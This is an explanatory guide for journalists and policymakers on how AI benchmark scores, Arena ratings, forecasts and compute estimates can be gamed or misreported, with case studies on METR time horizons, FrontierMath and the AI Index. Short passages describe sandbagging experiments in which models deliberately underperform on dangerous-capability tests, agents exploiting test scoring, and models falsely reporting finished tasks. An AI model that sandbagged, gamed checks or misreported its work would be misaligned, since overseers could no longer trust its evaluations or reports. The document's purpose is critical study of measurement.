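# How journalists and policymakers should weigh gameable numbers about AI progress

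## The four kinds of number and how each can be gamed

Journalists, officials and investors follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely through published numbers. The four most common kinds are scores on benchmarks and the leaderboards built from them, ratings from websites where visitors vote between AI models, probabilities that many forecasters or traders produce together, and estimates of how much computation went into training a model. People treat each as evidence of how capable AI systems are or how fast they are improving.

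*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes investors who fund developers with high scores, customers who rely on scores because they cannot easily judge the models themselves, and regulators who act on public signals and press coverage because they cannot directly see what a model can do. A developer therefore has reason to want a high number whatever its model can do, and occasionally has reason to want a low one.

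### What each number measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models. University groups, independent testers and the AI developers themselves write them. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test from 2024, is a well-known example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. The test has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each one a reported issue that programmers have since fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a change without seeing the tests that decide whether it passes. The score directly measures only the share of problems passed, but readers tend to take 80% to mean that the model can do 80% of a programmer's job. A leaderboard ranks many models by such scores, and often averages several benchmarks into one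 figure.

The crudest way to game a benchmark is to train the model on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train its model on to reach the top of a leaderboard. They did this for each of 4,507 models with results on BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 tasks. If the leaderboard averages scores, the median model has to be trained on 13 of the tasks. If it ranks models by how often each one beats the others, the median rises to 22. These are minimums, since the calculation assumes that training on a task makes the model the best at it. A subtler method, which doesn't require training on the test, is to run it many times, or with several versions of the model, and publish only the best result. This is known as selective disclosure.

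An arena score comes from votes. A visitor to the website types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, and a statistical formula turns many such votes into a rating for each model. The best-known site, Chatbot Arena, opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. The French government runs another, Compar:IA. An arena directly measures which answers its visitors liked, on the questions they happened to ask. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which has a co-author who works for Compar:IA, states that such rankings do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability, but headlines often present the top-ranked model as the most capable. A developer can game the rating by tuning the style of the answers or by testing many versions in private, and anyone with enough accounts can try to game it by voting.

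A forecast aggregate is one probability or date combined from many people's predictions. Some websites pool the estimates of volunteer forecasters. Prediction markets sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 90 cents, people read the price as a 90% chance. The figure reflects what a group of people believed, or would pay, at one moment about an event defined by a written rule. Readers often mistake it for the objective odds. A trader who wants the public to see a high probability can buy contracts until the price rises, which is cheapest when few others are trading. Someone who can influence the event can also bet on it and then bring it about.

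Compute estimates differ from the other three kinds of number because they measure what went into a model, not how it performs. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, defines training compute as the number of FLOP used to train the final version of a system, so it leaves out earlier experiments and abandoned attempts. Some developers publish the figure. For other models, outside researchers such as Epoch AI estimate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the hardware and how long it ran. Readers use the figure as a stand-in for capability, which has some basis because models trained with more compute tend to perform better.

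The hardware method requires a guess at how close the chips ran to their top speed. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large training runs at about 30 to 50%. With everything else the same, an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% falls to 3 × 10^25 at 30%. A developer that withholds some or all of its hardware details has a good deal of room to influence what outsiders conclude.

### Gaming, error and real improvement

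Gaming means raising or lowering a number without a matching change in what it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Gordienko and colleagues define it more narrowly, as strategic action to improve one model's place on a leaderboard. Their definition leaves out numbers that somebody wants to keep low.

Many wrong numbers involve no gaming. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had often failed, and experienced engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions because the model had not happened to use a particular function name. Faults like these lowered scores, which benefited nobody.

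Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can be either error or gaming. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a 2023 case in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved problems posted before 5 September 2021 and none posted later, which suggests it had memorised the answers. The result doesn't show whether the contamination was deliberate, since developers train on enormous amounts of public text that includes test questions. Reporters can usually establish that a score is inflated long before they can establish that anyone inflated it on purpose, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, concedes that widespread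 intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

Working hard to raise a score is not gaming either, if it also improves the product. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) scores automated code reviewers partly by whether software developers act on their suggestions. Its section on cheating ends by considering a vendor who games the test by making suggestions that developers really do act on. The paper accepts that nobody could tell this from honest improvement, which the benchmark is meant to encourage.

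In the hard cases, whether a number has been gamed depends on what it is supposed to mean. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of Chatbot Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share that came from the arena from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks showed limited benefit. That is an improvement if the rating stands only for how much arena visitors like the answers. But most news stories treat the rating as a measure of general ability, which hardly changed. Arena disputes parts of the study. In response to its complaint that large developers' models appear in more votes, Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

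### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The general principle behind all this is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. The version most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces it to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

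The slogan form of Goodhart's law gives little help in judging a particular number, because measures fail in different ways that need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure.

**Regressional.** Every measure is partly noise, so picking the highest score also selects for luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model on the arena twice, without telling the organisers that the entries were identical. One scored 1,052 points and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way and overlapped, so chance alone could explain the gap. A developer that could enter both copies and publish only the better one would gain 17 points without improving the model. According to the same study, Meta tested 27 private variants on the arena before releasing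 Llama 4.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, give a formula for the discount. When true quality and noise both follow a bell curve, and the noise averages zero, the best guess at the truth is

average + (observed score − average) × V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of true quality among the candidates and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose a developer's variants average 1,200 points and V and N are equal. A variant that scores 1,230 then has an expected true rating of 1,215, and half of its lead is luck. Nobody needs to cheat for this to happen, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable wherever a measure is inexact.

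**Extremal.** A score that tracks ability over its ordinary range can stop doing so at the far end. When SWE-bench Verified was new, a better score generally did mean a better programmer. But in the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI decided that further gains no longer meant much. Many of the remaining problems had faulty tests, which a model could pass mainly by having seen the answer. One test required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and its written reasoning showed that it did so by recalling roughly which release of the software had introduced that parameter. Scores on the same benchmark can therefore be more reliable in the middle of the scale than at the top.

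**Causal.** When two things rise together because something else drives both, raising one does nothing for the other. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so length is correlated with quality, but a developer who trains a model to write longer answers may get answers that are no better.

In 137,113 French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that using much more bold text (one standard deviation more) was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, after they controlled for the model and its other formatting. When they adjusted the ranking for formatting, one Mistral model fell from 3rd place to 24th. Arena adjusted its own ranking for emotional tone and emoji as well as layout, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped. None of this proves that voters were fooled. Good writers use headings too, and Zilinskas and colleagues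 found no sign that their adjusted ranking matched outside tests of capability any better than the raw one.

**Adversarial.** Someone with a different aim deliberately works against the measure. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a simulated Chatbot Arena without bot protection, where an attacker could raise a favourite model's ranking or lower a rival's with roughly a thousand votes. The researchers then worked with the arena's developers on defences that make such an attack much more expensive. Manheim and Garrabrant link this form to Campbell's law, an older relative of Goodhart's, under which an indicator attracts more corruption the more people use it to make decisions.

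The forms overlap in practice. When a developer tests dozens of variants and hides the low scores, the problem is regressional because choosing the highest score favors lucky results, and adversarial because the developer is exploiting that noise on purpose.

### When the aim is a low number

Most gaming pushes a number up, because high scores help sell models, but regulation can give developers a reason to push it down. Eriksson and colleagues describe "sandbagging", in which a developer understates what its model can do, for instance to avoid attention from safety regulators. In a 2024 experiment, Teun van der Weij and colleagues instructed models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while maintaining their performance on tests of harmless ones. This shows that sandbagging is possible, but it isn't evidence that any company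 has done it.

Developers can also have a reason to understate compute. Some laws place duties on a developer once training passes a set amount of compute, so a company near that line gains from a low figure. It might leave a stage of training out of its count, or disclose so little about its hardware that outside estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. If a company instead used better methods to train an equally capable model with fewer FLOP, its low figure would be accurate, but a regulator using compute as a proxy for capability would still miss a model the rule was meant to cover.

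### An announcement to work on

An invented press release might read, "Model X is number one on the arena, traders give its maker a 90% chance of keeping the lead, and it was trained with 5 x 10^25 FLOP." Together, these numbers give less support than they seem to for the conclusion that Model X is the most capable model in the world. The arena rank shows that visitors preferred its answers, but the release omits the margin. The 90% is the price of a bet on that same ranking, so it adds little independent support. Traders who suspected the maker of polishing its arena entries would have good reason to bet on it keeping the lead, and could be right. The FLOP figure describes the training and has no bearing on who leads, and it is unclear whether the company measured it or an outsider estimated it.

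A reporter or official who receives such numbers should first trace each one to where it first appeared, since the missing margins and conditions are usually there. The next step is to ask who gains if the number is high or low, because the answer suggests which kind of gaming to look for. The number then needs to be checked, and the check differs for a vote, a test score, a price and an engineering estimate. After that, the reporter or official can decide how far the number should move a belief or a decision, and find wording that gives readers the same impression. Whether a rule or an official report may rest on the number is best decided last, because writing a number into a rule makes it a target and may weaken its link to what it was meant to measure.

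## Tracing a number back to its source and recovering the lost caveats

Most numbers about AI reach reporters and officials at third or fourth hand. A tester or developer produces the figure, usually with a page of conditions. The developer repeats it in a launch post or in the system card, the technical document released with a new model, and news outlets cover the launch. Annual reports and briefings later collect a year of such figures, and the people who write strategy papers, testimony and bills take theirs from the briefings. Dave and colleagues point out that outlets also amplify some signals and weaken others by choosing what to cover. Their simulation of the whole system assumes that developers announce only new bests, so a developer's published score can only rise. *The Benchmark Trap* adds that journalists who describe AI progress through leaderboards help to perpetuate those leaderboards.

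Nobody on this route has to be careless for the caveats to vanish. A launch post has room for a score, a news story for a sentence about it, and a briefing for half a bullet point. DeepSeek's famous training cost travelled this way, without the condition that it covered only the final training run. To recover what went missing, a reader can walk the route backwards:

1. Copy the sentence exactly, with its unit and date. "2.7%" and "2.7 percentage points" are different claims.
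2. Open whatever the sentence credits, and repeat this until a page credits nobody else. That page is usually a leaderboard, a tester's results page or a system card.
3. At each stop, write down which test it was, who ran it, when, with what settings and margin of error, and who paid for it or had a say over the text.
4. At the last stop, read the footnotes, the FAQ and the list of updates. Testers tend to put their doubts and corrections there.
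5. Read the chain forwards again and mark where each detail dropped out.

The sources credited at the foot of a story may all trace back to one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits two, but both summarize the same MIT Technology Review story, which reports on work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The article is therefore three steps from its only original source.

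### The gap between American and Chinese models

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. In a highlight of its technical chapter, the *AI Index Report 2026* states that the performance gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed" and that the top US model leads by 2.7%. The highlight does not name the test.

The test, which appears a few pages later, is the voting site Arena. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points there and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. According to a footnote, the scores come from Arena's public leaderboard with "style control" on, which adjusts for the formatting of answers.

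The 2.7% is the 39-point difference divided by 1,464. Percentages suit quantities with a true zero, such as money or weight, and arena points don't have one. If Arena took 1,000 points off every model, no model would become any likelier to beat another, yet the gap would jump to 8.4%. Only the difference in points carries information. On the chess scale that Arena's resembles, a lead of d points gives the stronger side an expected share of the votes of

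1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 39-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of votes. In May 2023 the American lead was more than 300 points, which corresponds to about 85% or more. That drop is large, so the AI Index team had good grounds for reporting convergence in what voters prefer. But "closed" somewhat overstates the change when the split is still 56 to 44, and the figure covers only votes.

The Index describes February 2025 inconsistently. In one passage, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top US model. In another, DeepSeek matched and surpassed the top US systems. In a third, R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 5 points, or 0.4%. The 2025 edition had put the gap for that month at 1.7%, down from 9.26% in January 2024. The 2026 edition uses a later export of the leaderboard with style control on, which may explain the difference. A reader who compared the 1.7% in the 2025 edition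 with the 2.7% in the 2026 edition would conclude that the US lead had grown by one percentage point. Within the 2026 data, it grew from 5 leaderboard points to 39.

When the 2026 Index came out in April, Fortune (2026) kept much of the detail. Its reporter named Arena scores, explained that they show relative performance, and gave the starting point in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 led with more than 1,300 points against fewer than 1,000 for the best Chinese model. Blockport's *China Narrows AI Lead Over U.S. to 39 Arena Points* reports that GPT-4 led *by* more than 1,300 points, mistaking its score for its margin over the Chinese model.

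The 2.7% figure also lost its context. An AI-generated digest on Caixin Global (2026) gives "near parity (2.7% gap)" without mentioning Arena. AlgeriaTech names Arena but writes "2.7 percentage points", which wrongly implies that the gap is a difference in the share of questions each model answered correctly.

The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%", compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. crypto.news names the benchmarks behind the older range, including MMLU (general knowledge), MATH and HumanEval (programming). On those tests a percentage point is one question in a hundred, but the 2.7% comes from Arena votes, so the comparison mixes test scores with votes. The 2025 Index had comparable figures for the end of 2024, when the gaps on those three tests were down to 0.3, 1.6 and 3.7 points. The Next Web had the direction right, and it printed both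 Arena scores and the 39-point difference, so a careful reader could correct the claim.

United Nations University, the UN's academic arm, which advises governments, also repeats that the gap has effectively closed and that the US leads by 2.7%. It adds that six companies are within 25 points of each other on Arena, but the AI Index made that claim about four companies. The six companies' scores range from 1,424 to 1,503, a spread of 79 points. The mistake is easy to understand, because the Index mentions the four in one sentence and lists all six in the next.

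The Index warns, citing research, that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. This warning appears in the highlight right after the US-China item, so anyone who copies only that item omits the caveat.

The Index can also lose caveats, since it too is a secondary source. The same highlight gives "error rates up to 42%" for widely used benchmarks, and according to the text, this is the share of invalid questions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items found to be faulty when checked. If the term has its usual meaning here, the 42% applies only to 50 questions picked out by a screening method, and the error rate for the whole test could be far lower. An official would need to check the underlying study by Truong and colleagues before quoting the 42%.

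### METR's time horizon

A more complicated number has more conditions that can get lost. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate. An agent is a model running with tools, and a task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. Headlines normally use the 50% horizon, where the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

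METR begins by paying professionals to attempt its tasks, most of which belong to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, and falls back on estimates where it has no reliable human time. The agent then makes six attempts at each task. Reviewers examine suspicious passes, in case the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally METR fits a curve that ties the chance of success to the human time t:

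chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

which for 80% becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If β is 1, its 80% horizon is 3 hours. If β is 0.5, it is 45 minutes. Two models with the same headline number can therefore differ a great deal in how long a task they can handle dependably.

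METR estimates the error range by recalculating the horizon on many random resamples of its task families, tasks and attempts and measuring how much the result varies. Recent ranges have been wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had scored about five hours just months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks, METR has often guessed how long those take humans, and the best models now pass nearly everything. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

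METR released a new version on 20 November, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a story on the technology site Paktechstan, cites The Information for the current value: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal also reports METR's acknowledgment that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the five-hour figure for Opus 4.5.

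A published figure can go out of date even if no new model comes out. On 3 March 2026 METR removed a penalty term it had mistakenly included in its curve-fitting. According to a summary by 4o4 AI, the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Stories from February still carry the higher figures, and anyone quoting them would learn of the change only from METR's list of updates.

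#### What METR warns about

METR corrects most of the common misreadings of its time horizons on its own page. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human comparison is with somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, so an 8-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do what an experienced employee does in an 8-hour day. The tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR found similar growth but different horizons in other fields. It also warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it doesn't have the staff to test them all.

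"Half the time" is also an average across tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company gives such an agent a particular two-hour job, the agent will usually either succeed every time or fail every time, and the company can't tell which from the horizon.

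METR adds that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks and scored much lower when METR judged their work as a whole.

#### Objections and replies

Critics have objected that METR has too few long tasks. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from before the November update, called for tasks of 16 hours to five days. METR had conceded much of this in its March note (METR, 2026). It counted only about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours, and said the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction. The November version adds long tasks but relies on estimated human times. The post also criticized METR for not testing Claude Code and Codex, the tools in which many programmers run these models. METR's page lists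 both among the set-ups it chooses from, so critics' claims need to be traced to their source too.

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, and the early steps on METR's chart were smaller than they look. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots next to the horizons, and METR's November update has an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

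In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) questions the human completion times behind METR's horizons. METR averages the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. Counting the failed human attempts as well raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's timings were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler has not tested for one possible bias, that stronger professionals may have taken on the harder tasks, but has asked METR for the data. On this evidence, the estimated growth rate is much more reliable than any single horizon.

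The trend is firm only for the past. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gets a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's, but argues that the data fit several growth curves that imply different futures. It also finds that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten, because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR replies on its page that exponential growth fits far better than a linear or hyperbolic curve, but that comparison covers only models released up to March 2025, which leaves out the period people now argue about.

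The sharpest challenge comes from Naam (2026), whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Faisal gives the company figures as an adjusted 16 minutes and about nine minutes. These ratios are a strong reason not to read "a work week" as the size of job that a manager can delegate. They don't show that METR's measurements were off by a factor of 33, because Naam's estimates convert a general index of benchmark scores into METR hours, and the staff were delegating real work, which METR had already described as harder for AI than its tasks.

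According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

#### How the news stated it

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has a longer full title, which ends with the words "and are getting harder to measure". Faisal's headline about AI finishing a week's worth of human work omits the 50% success rate, as does the story below it. The story's opening paragraph does keep the restriction to checkable work. The summary shown with links to the story states that "no model cleared the bar" on judgment-heavy work, but the story itself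 reports the borderline result for Opus 5.5.

Newsroom America and Faisal also both wrongly say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. METR's original paper, from March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2024. The four-month rate comes from the January 2026 version and describes models since 2023. A reader who compares "four months originally" with "3.6 months now" would see almost no acceleration, when the estimated doubling time has roughly halved.

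### Which caveats reach the reader

The table compares what each text from the two cases includes in the passage containing the number. The sample is small and limited to texts that repeat two famous figures, so it cannot show how common any omission is across the press.

| Text | Date of the measurement | Tester | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, on the US-China gap | March 2026 | Arena | None |
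| The Next Web | March 2026 | Arena | None |
| Caixin Global, AI-generated digest | None | None | None |
| United Nations University | March 2026 | Arena | None |
| Newsroom America | Date of the story only | METR | None |
| Faisal | Date of METR's update | METR | None, but notes the estimated human times |
| Cotra | Date of the post only | METR | 5.3 to 66 hours |

People who repeat a number usually name the tester but almost never give the error range. The only author who gives the range works for the tester. The AI Index gives the 39-point arena gap without a margin of error, although Arena publishes margins for its scores, so a reporter who had only the Index could not have passed one on.

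Conflicts of interest are harder to see because they are seldom mentioned near the number. METR (2026) discloses its own in its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It worked under an unpaid agreement and had access to the model over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version, which Anthropic printed in its system card. METR adds that it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so a briefing that cites the summary as proof of compliance would misrepresent it.

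METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a similar disclosure. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and reveal which findings depended on the missing material. Newsroom America repeated the caveat, calling the study "heavily redacted" in the same sentence that gives the study's best-known figure, a possible doubling of the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. METR had disclosed the redactions in its first paragraph, where a hurried reporter would see them. The note on style control for the US-China gap was in a footnote, and none of the passages in the table mentions it.

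## Asking who gains from the number

Once a reporter or official knows where a number first appeared, they should look at who produced it, paid for it and passed it on. The same test works for each of them.

1. Which way would they like the number to move?
2. Can they move it, or at least choose which number the public sees?
3. What would it cost them if people found out?

Picking a convenient score matters as much as changing one, because few people can change a score but almost anybody can pick one. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Someone who wants urgent action can cite METR for 66 hours, and someone who thinks the concern is overdone can cite METR for 5.3.

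In the usual economic account of cheating, it pays when

G > c + p × L,

where G is the gain, c the cost of moving the number, p the chance of discovery and L the loss that follows discovery. Suppose an invented leaderboard operator could keep a $5 million customer by quietly favouring its model, at almost no cost, and that exposure would destroy a business worth $100 million. The favour pays only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. Nobody outside will know these values exactly, but the formula shows why a strong motive is less worrying when anyone can rerun the test than when one company holds all the data.

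| Party | Which way they would like the number to move | How they can move or choose it | Cost of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Up for ability; down for dangerous abilities, or for compute near a legal threshold | Train on the test, pick the settings, publish only good results | Bad press at a launch; more if a regulator relied on the figure |
| Test makers and leaderboard operators | Whichever way keeps people quoting the test and customers paying | Write the tasks, set the scoring, decide who gets early access | High, since they sell trust |
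| Investors | Up for companies they own | Fund testers, publicise good results | Low, unless they hid the stake |
| Traders | Towards the side they have bet on | Buy or sell; occasionally influence the event | Usually the money lost on the trade; a ban or prosecution for some insider trading |
| Governments | Up for their own country when claiming success; up for a rival when asking for money | Run tests, choose comparisons, control access | Political, and slow to arrive |
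| Advocates who expect rapid progress | Up, and steeply | Pick the steepest trend, fund forecasts | Credibility, often years later |
| Sceptics | Flat or down | Pick the weakest score or an old test | Credibility, when a new model does better |
| Newsrooms | Towards a surprise, in either direction | Choose the number and write the headline | Corrections and lost trust |

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

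FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 and kept private. An Ars Technica story from that month, quoted in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, reported that the secrecy was meant to prevent developers from training on the problems. In December OpenAI, which had paid for the test, announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%. OpenAI used the comparison in its marketing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

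Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could read both the problems and the solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50 problems, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions.

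Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch and got an answer before the o3 announcement. A version of its paper dated 20 December thanked OpenAI for its support but did not explain who owned the problems or who could read the answers. These details came out after a contractor complained in a LessWrong post that the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems did not know about OpenAI's role.

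Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director at Epoch AI, apologised and, according to Fortune (2025), said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. By Epoch AI's own account, the contract stopped it from naming OpenAI publicly, but it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It has since promised to disclose sponsorship and data access to contributors before they take part, and to the public without being asked.

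OpenAI wanted a high score and had the means to inflate it. None of these accounts contains evidence that it trained on the problems, but readers in December had been given a false reason to think it couldn't have. The holdout couldn't settle the question either, because Epoch AI was still finishing it when it published the clarification, after o3's score had come out. At that point, a careful reporter could have written just that o3 scored about 25% on a test that OpenAI had funded and could mostly read.

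### Arena and its customers

Arena's customers include the companies it ranks. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. When it raised its first funding that year, Arena, then called LMArena, promised to "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how Arena's users respond to models.

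SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reported a January funding round that tripled the company's value in seven months. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put annualised revenue at $30 million in December and $100 million in June. On 8 October Arena announced that it had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round, and the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell joined it. In the announcement, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and that it was starting to fill that role.

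Arena gains when developers test often and the public cares who comes first, though it doesn't obviously gain from any particular winner. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says Arena's customers pay by how much testing they run, which ties its growth to the pace of model releases. The leading developers cite Arena ranks when they launch models, and The Next Web reports that Arena's only direct competitor, Yupp, closed in March. Both make a place on the leaderboard more valuable, and Yupp's closure also leaves fewer outsiders with similar data who could notice a mistake.

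Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has described its paid service as competing "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, companies that help developers refine their models with human feedback. A developer that buys a close analysis of what Arena's voters like may therefore be buying help with its next rating. In the training experiment by Singh and colleagues, data from the arena more than doubled a model's win rate on arena-style questions, which suggests that such help could be very effective.

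Arena now also ranks models on what it calls alignment. It looks at whether a model takes actions the user didn't ask for, credits statements to the wrong source, or falsely reports finishing a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Developers have an additional reason to want a high rank here because they could show it to regulators as well as customers.

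Anyone who quotes an Arena rank in an important story could ask the company a few questions. Which of the ranked developers pay it? How much of its revenue comes from the one that pays the most? Do paying developers get anything that could affect the public ranking, such as more private tests before a launch? Do any of its investors also own part of a developer on the leaderboard?

Even a scrupulous test maker has weak reasons to keep a test in good repair. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a model's score as

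score = true quality + bias + noise / B,

where B is the validity of the benchmark, roughly how well its questions still separate the best models. B falls as models master the easy questions and as answers leak. Restoring it means paying experts to write harder ones. Society gains V(B) from a valid test, but the maker can turn only a fraction α of that into income, so it stops spending when α times the benefit of one more dollar equals its cost. Since α is below 1, it stops too early. A leaderboard can go stale this way without a single dishonest decision. The paper's evidence on how scarce such experts are comes from micro1, a platform for expert workers that would presumably gain if the world spent more on them. The algebra doesn't depend on that data.

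### Reputation and independence

People who sell evaluations can reasonably answer that their reputation is worth more to them than any one customer. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* explains that it uses no anonymous raters, only experts who have spent decades building public reputations, because they are harder to pressure quietly. In the formula above, reputation makes L large. A famous evaluator with many customers could lose far more from one exposed favour than it could earn from it.

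But a large L matters little if p is close to zero. The FrontierMath arrangement became widely known because one contractor was willing to post about it. An evaluator also has a reputation with both the public, which wants it to be strict, and the developers who hire it, who might prefer someone discreet and easy to work with. Reputation is a real safeguard when outsiders can check the work, but a weak one when the evaluator works under a confidentiality agreement on evidence that only the developer holds.

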